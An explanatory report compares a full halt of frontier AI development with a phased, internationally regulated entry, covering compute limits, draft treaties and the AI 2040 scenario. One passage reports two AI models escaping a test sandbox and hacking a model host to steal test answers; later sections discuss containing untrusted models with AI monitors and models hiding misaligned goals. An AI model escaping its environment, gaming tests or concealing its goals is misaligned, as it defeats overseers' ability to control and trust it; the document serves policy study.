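# Whether a slow, internationally regulated entry to AGI could be enforced, and why a full shutdown of AI development is judged implausible

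## The two proposals and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is improving quickly, and many of its developers fear that it will soon improve faster than anyone can make it safe. Proposals for an international response come in two main kinds. Some people want governments to stop the development of more capable AI. Others want development to continue under rules, slowly and in stages, with companies and countries moving together. The two camps disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about whether the world can stop its development or only slow it by agreement.

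Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, notes in *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff* that both plans require the world to gather its AI chips early on in places that inspectors can easily monitor. The plans differ in what anyone may then do with the chips, and explaining that difference requires a few technical terms.

### Terms and scales

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) requires a single system to have high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the best humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Aguirre imagines systems that run hundreds of times faster than people and could replace whole companies or nations.

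Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it. A ban on "frontier" work therefore needs a fixed threshold, or what it covers will change each year.

Training builds a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A law can restrict training and leave inference alone, but inference can also help develop new models, as when an AI agent writes code for the next one.

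Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that both activities need. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the largest data centres are the size of small cities and use a whole power plant's output. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Outside analysts put GPT-4's run at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so one H100 would need 10¹⁰ seconds for such a run, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days in theory, but closer to a month in practice, because chips in a large run are idle much of the time until data reaches them. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so 50,000 chips that are each twice as fast make 100,000 H100-equivalents.

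Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. In a little over four years, matching the 10²⁵ FLOP run would take only 10²³ FLOP, which a hundred H100s could complete in a month. Any limit written in FLOP therefore gets weaker unless somebody keeps lowering it.

### From full shutdown to voluntary pacing

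The proposals run from strict to mild, and what each leaves legal separates them better than their names do.

| Proposal | What stops | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | All AI development; in some versions also existing general-purpose models and the production of AI chips | Ordinary computing; in less sweeping versions, narrow AI such as chess programs |
| Halt | Work that makes frontier AI more capable | Use of existing models, narrow tools, and usually training below a set size |
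| Phased entry | Training above a capability ceiling, which rises by agreement | Frontier development under the ceiling, in monitored data centres, and sale of the results |
| Pacing by companies | Whatever the companies choose to postpone | Everything |

A few campaigners want a full shutdown. They ask governments to destroy every model at or above GPT-4's level and ban such models permanently. Others would also destroy the chip factories and the machines that print circuits onto chips.

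Most treaty proposals called "shutdowns" are really halts, which are much milder than a full shutdown. Raemon's "Global Shutdown" would forbid frontier development on the monitored chips and might require an international body's approval for research into new algorithms, but it could still let people run existing models that seem safe. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, likewise keeps today's applications in use. The objection that the world will never give up its chatbots is therefore a good one against a full shutdown, but it doesn't apply to a halt.

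Proposed halts also differ in what they prohibit and how they would end. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, from October 2025, calls for prohibiting only superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Read literally, it permits AGI. Aguirre would stop development earlier, with hard caps on the compute used to train AI and to run it. He would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

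The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed version of phased entry. In its scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and they pause for years at about the level of top human experts. A schedule with a long pause is similar to a halt that governments can lift, except that capability rises by default under a schedule, while under a halt nothing advances until somebody makes the case for it. One can also follow the other, and a commenter on Raemon's post suggests a short halt to prepare for a phased entry.

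In 2026, "pacing" came to mean deliberately slowing frontier AI progress without stopping it. Companies can do some of this without a treaty, but their record is poor. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that kept its promise would also achieve little alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) says that one lab could pause immediately, but that the main effect would be to change which company leads.

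Holding back a product is different from any of these. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its models. The models still existed, and a delayed release does not by itself stop a company from training the next one.

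### The 2023 pause letter

The public argument over stopping AI grew quickly once the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

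This halt was short compared with the others in the table. The signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". The precedents they cited were human cloning, the modification of inheritable human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new and sometimes dangerous abilities. But they did not explain how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4" or how anyone would verify that a rival had stopped.

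No laboratory paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) recounts two criticisms of the letter. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, said the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics thought the letter exaggerated what models could do at the time. Six months later, Aguirre, who had organised the letter, was talking about "slowing down" AI instead of a six-month pause.

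The letter had more success in shifting the debate. Over the next year, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the American government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) welcomed all three measures but complained that companies had, if anything, sped up AI development. It is hard to know how much of the government action the letter caused, since GPT-4 and its rivals were also alarming people. None of the three measures limited how capable a model could become.

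### Automated AI research and the 2026 statement

The question became urgent in 2026 because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in June that, by May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The length of task that AI models could complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Its model in May 2025 achieved a threefold speedup on average, and a newer one in April 2026 achieved about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

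These numbers come from a company that sells the models, and some of them make the models look better than they are. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity and that the 52-fold figure does not carry over to real training runs. The evidence that models can carry out research is also much stronger than the evidence that they can choose what research to do. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in a wrong direction and asked models what they would have done next. A second model, which could see how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

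Still, a developer does not need brilliant AI researchers to speed up a great deal, because most progress in the field is incremental. Developers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. The possibility that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If that happens, governments will have less time between noticing a dangerous advance and facing its results. Progress would then depend mostly on how much compute the AI researchers have, so controlling chips would be a more effective way to control progress than it was before. The same researchers could also find training methods that need less compute, which would make a FLOP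 limit go out of date faster.

OpenAI disclosed that in July two of its models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the incident, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

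A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

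They did not ask anyone to slow down now. They did not say at what level of capability a slowdown should begin, and they proposed no treaty, inspectorate or penalty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

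So the statement does not commit its signatories to a halt or a phased entry. It does address a need common to both plans that the 2023 letter left out, which is a way to see what other developers are doing.

### Wanting restraint, checking it and agreeing to it

Arguments about slowing AI often fail to separate three questions: whether restraint is desirable, whether anyone could check that others were complying, and whether governments would agree to it.

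Someone can want a shutdown and doubt that it will happen, and saying they want it may make it a little more likely. People who confuse wanting a shutdown with expecting one can end up in odd positions. A commenter on Raemon's post, who was handing out flyers for the campaign group PauseAI, describes meeting a former MIRI researcher who was very worried about AI but would not sign the group's petition, saying that a shutdown was not feasible.

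Whether restraint is desirable depends on how likely a disaster is and on the harm delay would do, such as by making cures arrive later. A large separate literature covers that dispute. Enforcement depends on whether countries would agree to restraint and whether their compliance could be checked, and people who favour restraint disagree about both.

Anthropic is fairly pessimistic about verifying compliance. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continues could gain the lead. They note that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that inspectors who work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand could make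 an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide, so the obstacle would be political.

There are many political obstacles. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea an extremely complex form of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow. Raemon thinks world leaders would have to take AI much more seriously even to get the chips monitored, and that other expensive plans would then become easier too.

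Better checking makes agreement easier, because a government that cannot see whether its rivals have slowed down has a strong reason to keep going, even if it would like everyone to stop. Checking can also take longer to arrange than agreement. A frightening accident can change politicians' minds within weeks, while the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, according to the estimate Alexander reports.

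## How a halt would work

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. It is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons for each and on the arms-control treaties that inspired it. The team does not expect governments to sign it soon, but wants a text to be ready if world leaders become alarmed enough to use one.

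In Article I, member countries promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on their territory. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the rest of the agreement relies mostly on things they can measure. Any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that exceeded them could not defend itself by saying it meant to build something less capable.

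### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the size of the training run instead. The times in the table are based on their assumption that the chips work in a fast, low-precision mode at half their top speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
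|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 3 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal only with approval | 7.3 days to 2 years | 3 hours to 12 days |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal | More than 73 days | More than 28 hours |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal | More than 2 years | More than 12 days |

To get approval for a training run, a developer must submit the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and let officials examine the data under supervision. The developer may use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both agree in writing. During training, officials can ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model's behaviour worries them. They can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

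Suppose a company wants to spend 2 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which would take a little over two days. If it is training a model from scratch, the run is 20 times the lower limit and a fifth of the upper one, so it may go ahead once both inspectors approve. If it is improving an existing model, the run exceeds the 10²³ FLOP limit for that kind of work. The same run would still be illegal on 16 H100s in a back room, because the rules depend on the size of the run and not on where it happens. Sixteen chips would need about five months, but inspectors might well miss them.

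These limits are low. GPT-4's training run was more than ten times the upper limit, and the run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model still near the state of the art in August 2025, was three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using all of them. Developers have released many of these models for anyone to download, so governments cannot recover every copy. They can still try to stop people from making large improvements to the models, which is why there is a separate limit on further training.

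Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. They also reject waiting until models look more threatening, because by then there would be more chips to find and perhaps secret government data centres.

### Rules for chips and research

A limit on training achieves little if people can train in secret. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size.

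Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while people with small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if fast enough cables connect them, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a cluster. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic for the smallest clusters, since Scher and colleagues write in an appendix that finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100s could take two years.

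Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the data centre. It also lets the governing council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then withdraw. Under Article VII, inspectors check what the registered chips are doing, and if they cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

Article VIII restricts research because better methods would let a developer train a more capable model in a run that stays under the limit. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. Officials would decide which of this work may continue under monitoring and which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

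Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One precedent they cite is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private company produced it. AI is probably a harder case, because much of the relevant knowledge is already privately held around the world, and a better way to train a drug-discovery model might also improve a chatbot. Officials would have to decide whether such a project was banned before considering whether inspectors could detect banned work.

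### The United States, China and everyone else

The United States and China would run the agreement together as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that manages the chip register, the inspections and the research rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

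Other members would have little power. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. The council could admit more countries, and is expected to include some with particular influence over AI development.

The consensus rule weakens the inspections. A government that suspects secret work can ask for a short-notice inspection, and if the whole council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and would have reason for suspicion if the other refused an inspection.

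Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries that don't join, and would need permission to sell them even other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries under the same monitoring, although the authors suggest that members could end these rentals too. Access to chips would be one of the main reasons to join, since only members would be allowed to own large clusters.

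The halt also applies to countries that don't join. If credible evidence shows that a non-member is trying to build superintelligence, members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, members may act against it as they would against any other non-member. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because of its political position. It could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

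### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues describe one way governments could reach the agreement gradually. The United States and China would start by promising not to use AI for certain purposes, such as attacks on power grids, and by tracking their own chips. They would then tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs, and later test inspection methods together. The limits would come into force only after that. Although this plan has stages, it is not a phased entry, because each stage increases the amount of checking, not the permitted level of capability.

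The agreement has no end date and doesn't set out conditions for ending the halt. In their commentary, the authors suggest several. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a record of several years of solving its problems. Experts should agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. There should be strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

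The authors think that all this could take decades, and that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They do not say how anyone would measure whether the conditions had been met. Because the council needs consensus to relax the rules, either the United States or China could block any relaxation indefinitely. Either could also withdraw, so the halt might last only until one of them no longer wanted it.

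### Looser and stricter versions

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The draft has the same FLOP limits and 16-chip threshold as the MIRI agreement, but it shares power more widely. A new International Superintelligence Agency would have a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Most decisions would need only a majority, so no single country could block an inspection.

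The book's draft is also looser about medium-sized training runs. A developer who reports one may start after 30 days if the agency has neither replied nor asked for more time, whereas under the MIRI agreement the developer must wait until both inspectors sign. Smaller countries would probably prefer the book's draft. But under it, the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on their own AI industries, so the two-member council looks easier to negotiate.

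*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building more of the enforcement into the chips. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines hardware that cannot carry out a training run above a set size, a registry that tracks chips from factory to user, and legal controls on exports and production. The paper does not settle on a limit, but it mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical proposal for an initial ceiling, ten times MIRI's. With such hardware, a halt would depend less on inspectors noticing violations, though the paper acknowledges that not all of the hardware mechanisms are ready to use.

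Aguirre would cap both the compute used to train AI and the compute used to run it, while the MIRI agreement caps only training compute. A cap on training alone would not restrict two kinds of improvement. Many copies of a model, working together at high speed, could do things that one copy could not, and some models perform better when they use more compute on each answer.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

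The AI Futures Project calls its phased entry Plan A. It also sketches Plan S, in which countries stop making frontier AI more capable. One of its authors told a critic that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". The strictest version of a shutdown would get rid of the AI chips.

Their main concern, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, is that Plan S could well break down after about ten years, even if governments carried it out competently, and that a dangerous race would then start again. They recommend Plan A to people who expect the deal to be unstable and who think that building more capable AI early in the deal would be helpful and safe. They think the best versions of Plan S assume from the start that the deal will eventually end.

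A reader of the scenario suggested that governments could keep the race from restarting by destroying much of the existing AI chips, the chip factories, the most advanced machines for printing circuits and the equipment for building those machines, and by splitting up the teams who know how to make them. Governments would then mainly have to watch for new factories, which are much easier to find than new algorithms.

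One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, and that governments willing to adopt Plan A might also accept it. The drawback is that a covert project would be a greater threat. Under Plan A, a secret stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage, because everyone else has far more computing power. If other countries had destroyed their chips, the same stock might be decisive. By 2040 the covert project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient than in 2030 and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart. The author did not think it obvious which plan would do better.

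Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the chip industry. They estimate that a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give other countries much longer to intervene. They decided against dismantling because they think monitoring can work and AI chips have many safe uses. Dismantling would also still require inspectors to check that the remaining chip factories were not making AI chips.

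A middle option is to let research continue but keep compute scarce. A contributor to the AI Futures Project's scenario guesses that in many cases this alone could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years.

### The bright line and how it moves

The main practical argument for a halt is that a ban on all large training runs is easier to check than rules that allow some of them. Under a ban, inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is carrying out a large run. Under a phased entry, they also have to predict whether each permitted run will produce a system above that year's ceiling.

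Numerical limits also prevent arguments about what a treaty's words mean. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Inspectors could also enforce a halt with cruder tools, such as replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so the chips could still run existing models.

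This argument works well for the upper limit but less well for the rest of the agreement. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is illegal unless officials have made an exception for it. But two inspectors have to approve a run of 10²³ FLOP, officials have to keep a list of approved methods, and the research ban depends on whether a project would "materially advance toward ASI". These are graded permissions too, but the halt applies them to much less capable models, so a mistake would probably do less harm.

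A limit written in FLOP also has to be lowered over time, because it gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Officials could lower the training limits to compensate, but they would then have to register smaller clusters. The threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, which by MIRI's comparison is about as powerful as an ordinary home computer. No government could inspect every home computer, so a halt could last for decades only if the research ban greatly slowed this decline.

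Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the compute cap whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The MIRI agreement lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes at once, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. Either the United States or China could therefore let the cap weaken by withholding its approval.

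Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat this verdict in the conference version, published in July under the same title.

The technical half of the verdict was more convincing in 2025. The agreement leaves existing models in use, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that those models could contribute much to creating superintelligence. By May 2026, Claude models were writing most of Anthropic's new code. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would take more invasive measures. A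 halt that began now would probably need something like Aguirre's cap on running AI, and inspectors would have to look for more than large training runs.

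## How a phased entry would work

A phased entry needs rules for restarting as well as rules for stopping. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, attempts to provide both through a single year-by-year scenario running from 2027 to 2040. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the group used a scenario to test its own proposal because it thinks most AI policy proposals fail once somebody tries to write a believable story in which they succeed.

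The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it recommends the policies and predicts what would follow from them. The scenario assumes that the American government chooses wisely throughout, while China and everyone else behave as the project thinks they really would. Five of the six authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto. All five think an unrestrained race is the most likely outcome. The mix of advice and forecasting drew criticism from Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the drafts. He complained that readers cannot easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

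Thomas Larsen and his co-authors describe a scenario in which nobody slows down. AI systems take over writing AI code in early 2030, match top human experts in every field late that year, and are superintelligent by early 2031. The last stretch takes about two months. Under Plan A, the same things happen in the same order, but over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", as Larsen, the lead author, puts it in Axios' *First look* (2026).

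### 2029: a deal and a stop to training

In the scenario, the American president proposes a slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Neither government trusts the other, so the first year's measures are crude and easy to check. The owners of large data centres and chip factories publish their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Hamamoto writes that by the end of the year each government is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

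Meanwhile, nobody may start a new training run. People can go on using existing models, and the two governments install devices in each other's data centres to verify that no new training is happening. The terms of this halt are stricter than MIRI's, which let anyone train a small model without permission, but the halt is much shorter. Most of the world joins the agreement within the year, forming a group called the Consortium, and training resumes in January 2030.

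That looks very early, since the monitoring technology may take one to two years to prepare. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* bases the date on an assumption that members quickly become confident they can stop anyone from stealing the models. Governments that were not confident could stay paused, so the date is not essential. But the plan does depend on governments eventually agreeing about whether theft is preventable. If they never agreed, the first phase would become a long halt.

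### 2030 to 2035: a rising ceiling

From 2030, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek may train more capable models, up to a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. The companies can still sell what they make, but they have to train and run their models in licensed data centres, which *Introducing Plan A* calls "whitesites". Governments move nearly all existing chips to these sites, and factories send new chips straight there. Auditors from each country inspect the other's sites.

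Each country regulates its own companies and lets the others check, as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains in the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. No world regulator runs the system. To go further, a company needs a safety case, a structured argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a set limit.

The most unusual rule is total research transparency. Companies must publish the architecture of their models, their training methods, their alignment techniques and what goes on in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the Consortium decides what to regulate. Members look at each other's research, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps ban it. The rules can therefore change as the research does, which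 would be hard to achieve under a treaty with a fixed list of forbidden methods.

Openness has two other purposes. It makes it harder for a company to secretly train its model to be loyal to its chief executive or government, because outsiders can see how the model was trained. It also gives companies less reason to race, because a company gains little by finding the best method first if its rivals can copy it the same week.

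Other companies and countries catch up because they can read the leaders' methods and because the ceiling stops the leaders from getting further ahead. By the mid-2030s dozens of companies in many countries are at the frontier. Countries other than the United States and China have little say over the rules, but accept them in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the income. According to Hamamoto, the scenario gives 35% of the world's compute and robots to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else, mainly nuclear powers and countries that have data centres or make chips.

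Under the proposal quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the public could read how the models are made and use them, but companies would not publish the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove safeguards such as its refusal to help make a biological weapon. A covert project that obtained a top-expert model might also need only those two months to reach superintelligence.

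### More chips instead of better methods

Under the proposal, most of the progress should come from more compute rather than better methods. Methods are harder to control because nobody can recall one once it has leaked, and covert projects can copy any that are published. Compute depends on chips that covert projects can't copy and data centres that a government can switch off.

It is not obvious how to hold back new methods while requiring everyone to publish them. Part of the answer is to limit the large experiments that researchers use to find improvements. The AI Futures Project would also like to encourage methods that work only at a large scale, because a small secret project could not use them, but it has not worked out how. It also doesn't know how much limiting large experiments would slow progress. Its best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make the final acceleration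 towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 3.5 and 8.

The emphasis on compute could make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. One of the scenario's reporting thresholds, 2,800 H100-equivalents, is meant to be 0.001% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 280 million H100-equivalents near the start of the deal. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this "dry tinder". If the rules collapsed, companies could turn all those chips to AI research at once, and progress might be faster than if there had never been a deal.

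The proposed solution is to ensure that the new chips would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese machines, but China would destroy the machines first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Governments could also give each other remote kill switches. In either case, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, ideally without any deaths.

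Larsen accepts that building so many chips is wise only if fast scaling brings large benefits, the monitoring is reliable and the destruction would really happen. The AI Futures Project concedes that a version of Plan A that limited compute instead of methods would be easier to enforce.

### 2035: a pause at the level of top experts

Under Plan A, the Consortium stops raising the ceiling on AI capabilities in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field. The plan therefore allows AGI, and the pause is meant to delay the step from AGI to superintelligence.

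Companies can still legally run and sell enormous numbers of expert-level models, but they can't make smarter ones. The proposal sets the limit at this level on the view that people could contain such models without fully trusting them, but couldn't do the same with a superintelligence.

*Introducing Plan A* describes containing AI models in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Guards search people for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Teams of people, and AIs pretending to be hostile, constantly try to break the defences.

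The contained models spend much of their time on alignment research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the work. He thought a few years might be enough with a billion human-level AIs that thought 100 times faster and were not deceptive. Testing alone can't establish that a model is aligned, because a capable model with the wrong goals might realise this and hide them until it no longer needed to.

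Asking AIs that nobody fully trusts to work out how to make AIs trustworthy is circular. The plan is meant to get around this gradually. People would first get whatever useful work they could from closely guarded models and use it to build somewhat more honest ones, which could then do more of the research. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust the models in 2039. Those dates are guesses, and if the problem were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely.

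### 2040: the restart

In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the rules, and companies resume a careful advance to superintelligence. Governments and other institutions hand over more and more of their work to AI systems, until people could no longer shut the systems down. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, suggests in *Introducing Plan A* that presidents would still make policy but AI would have the final say over launching nuclear weapons.

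Reversibility is one of the Consortium's four founding principles, along with buying time, research transparency and spreading AI widely. It ends with the handover in 2040, a decision that every earlier step prepares for and that nobody can take back. A mistake about whether the models are aligned would therefore matter far more than a mistake about the speed of any earlier step. Alexander adds that superintelligence follows the handover so quickly only to keep the story moving, and that he would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure.

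### Growth and jobs during the slowdown

The AI Futures Project expects this slowdown to be the fastest economic change in history. Its figures are assumptions from its own model, which it describes as "relatively scrappy", noting that none of the team are economists. In the model, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with about 3% in an ordinary year, and by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. That would make it about 90 times as large after eight years.

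In the scenario, most people lose their jobs. Hamamoto, who checked the scenario in October, reports that the share of Americans in work falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. 80,000 Hours puts the share at 8% by 2036 or 2037. These figures conflict, so the downward trend deserves more attention than the exact numbers.

To keep the transition slow, countries in the Consortium let the world's stock of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold each year, and they confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies have to buy permits, at about $200,000 per robot, and most of the money goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 each in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years. The authors think this is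 unfair and call it a concession to politics.

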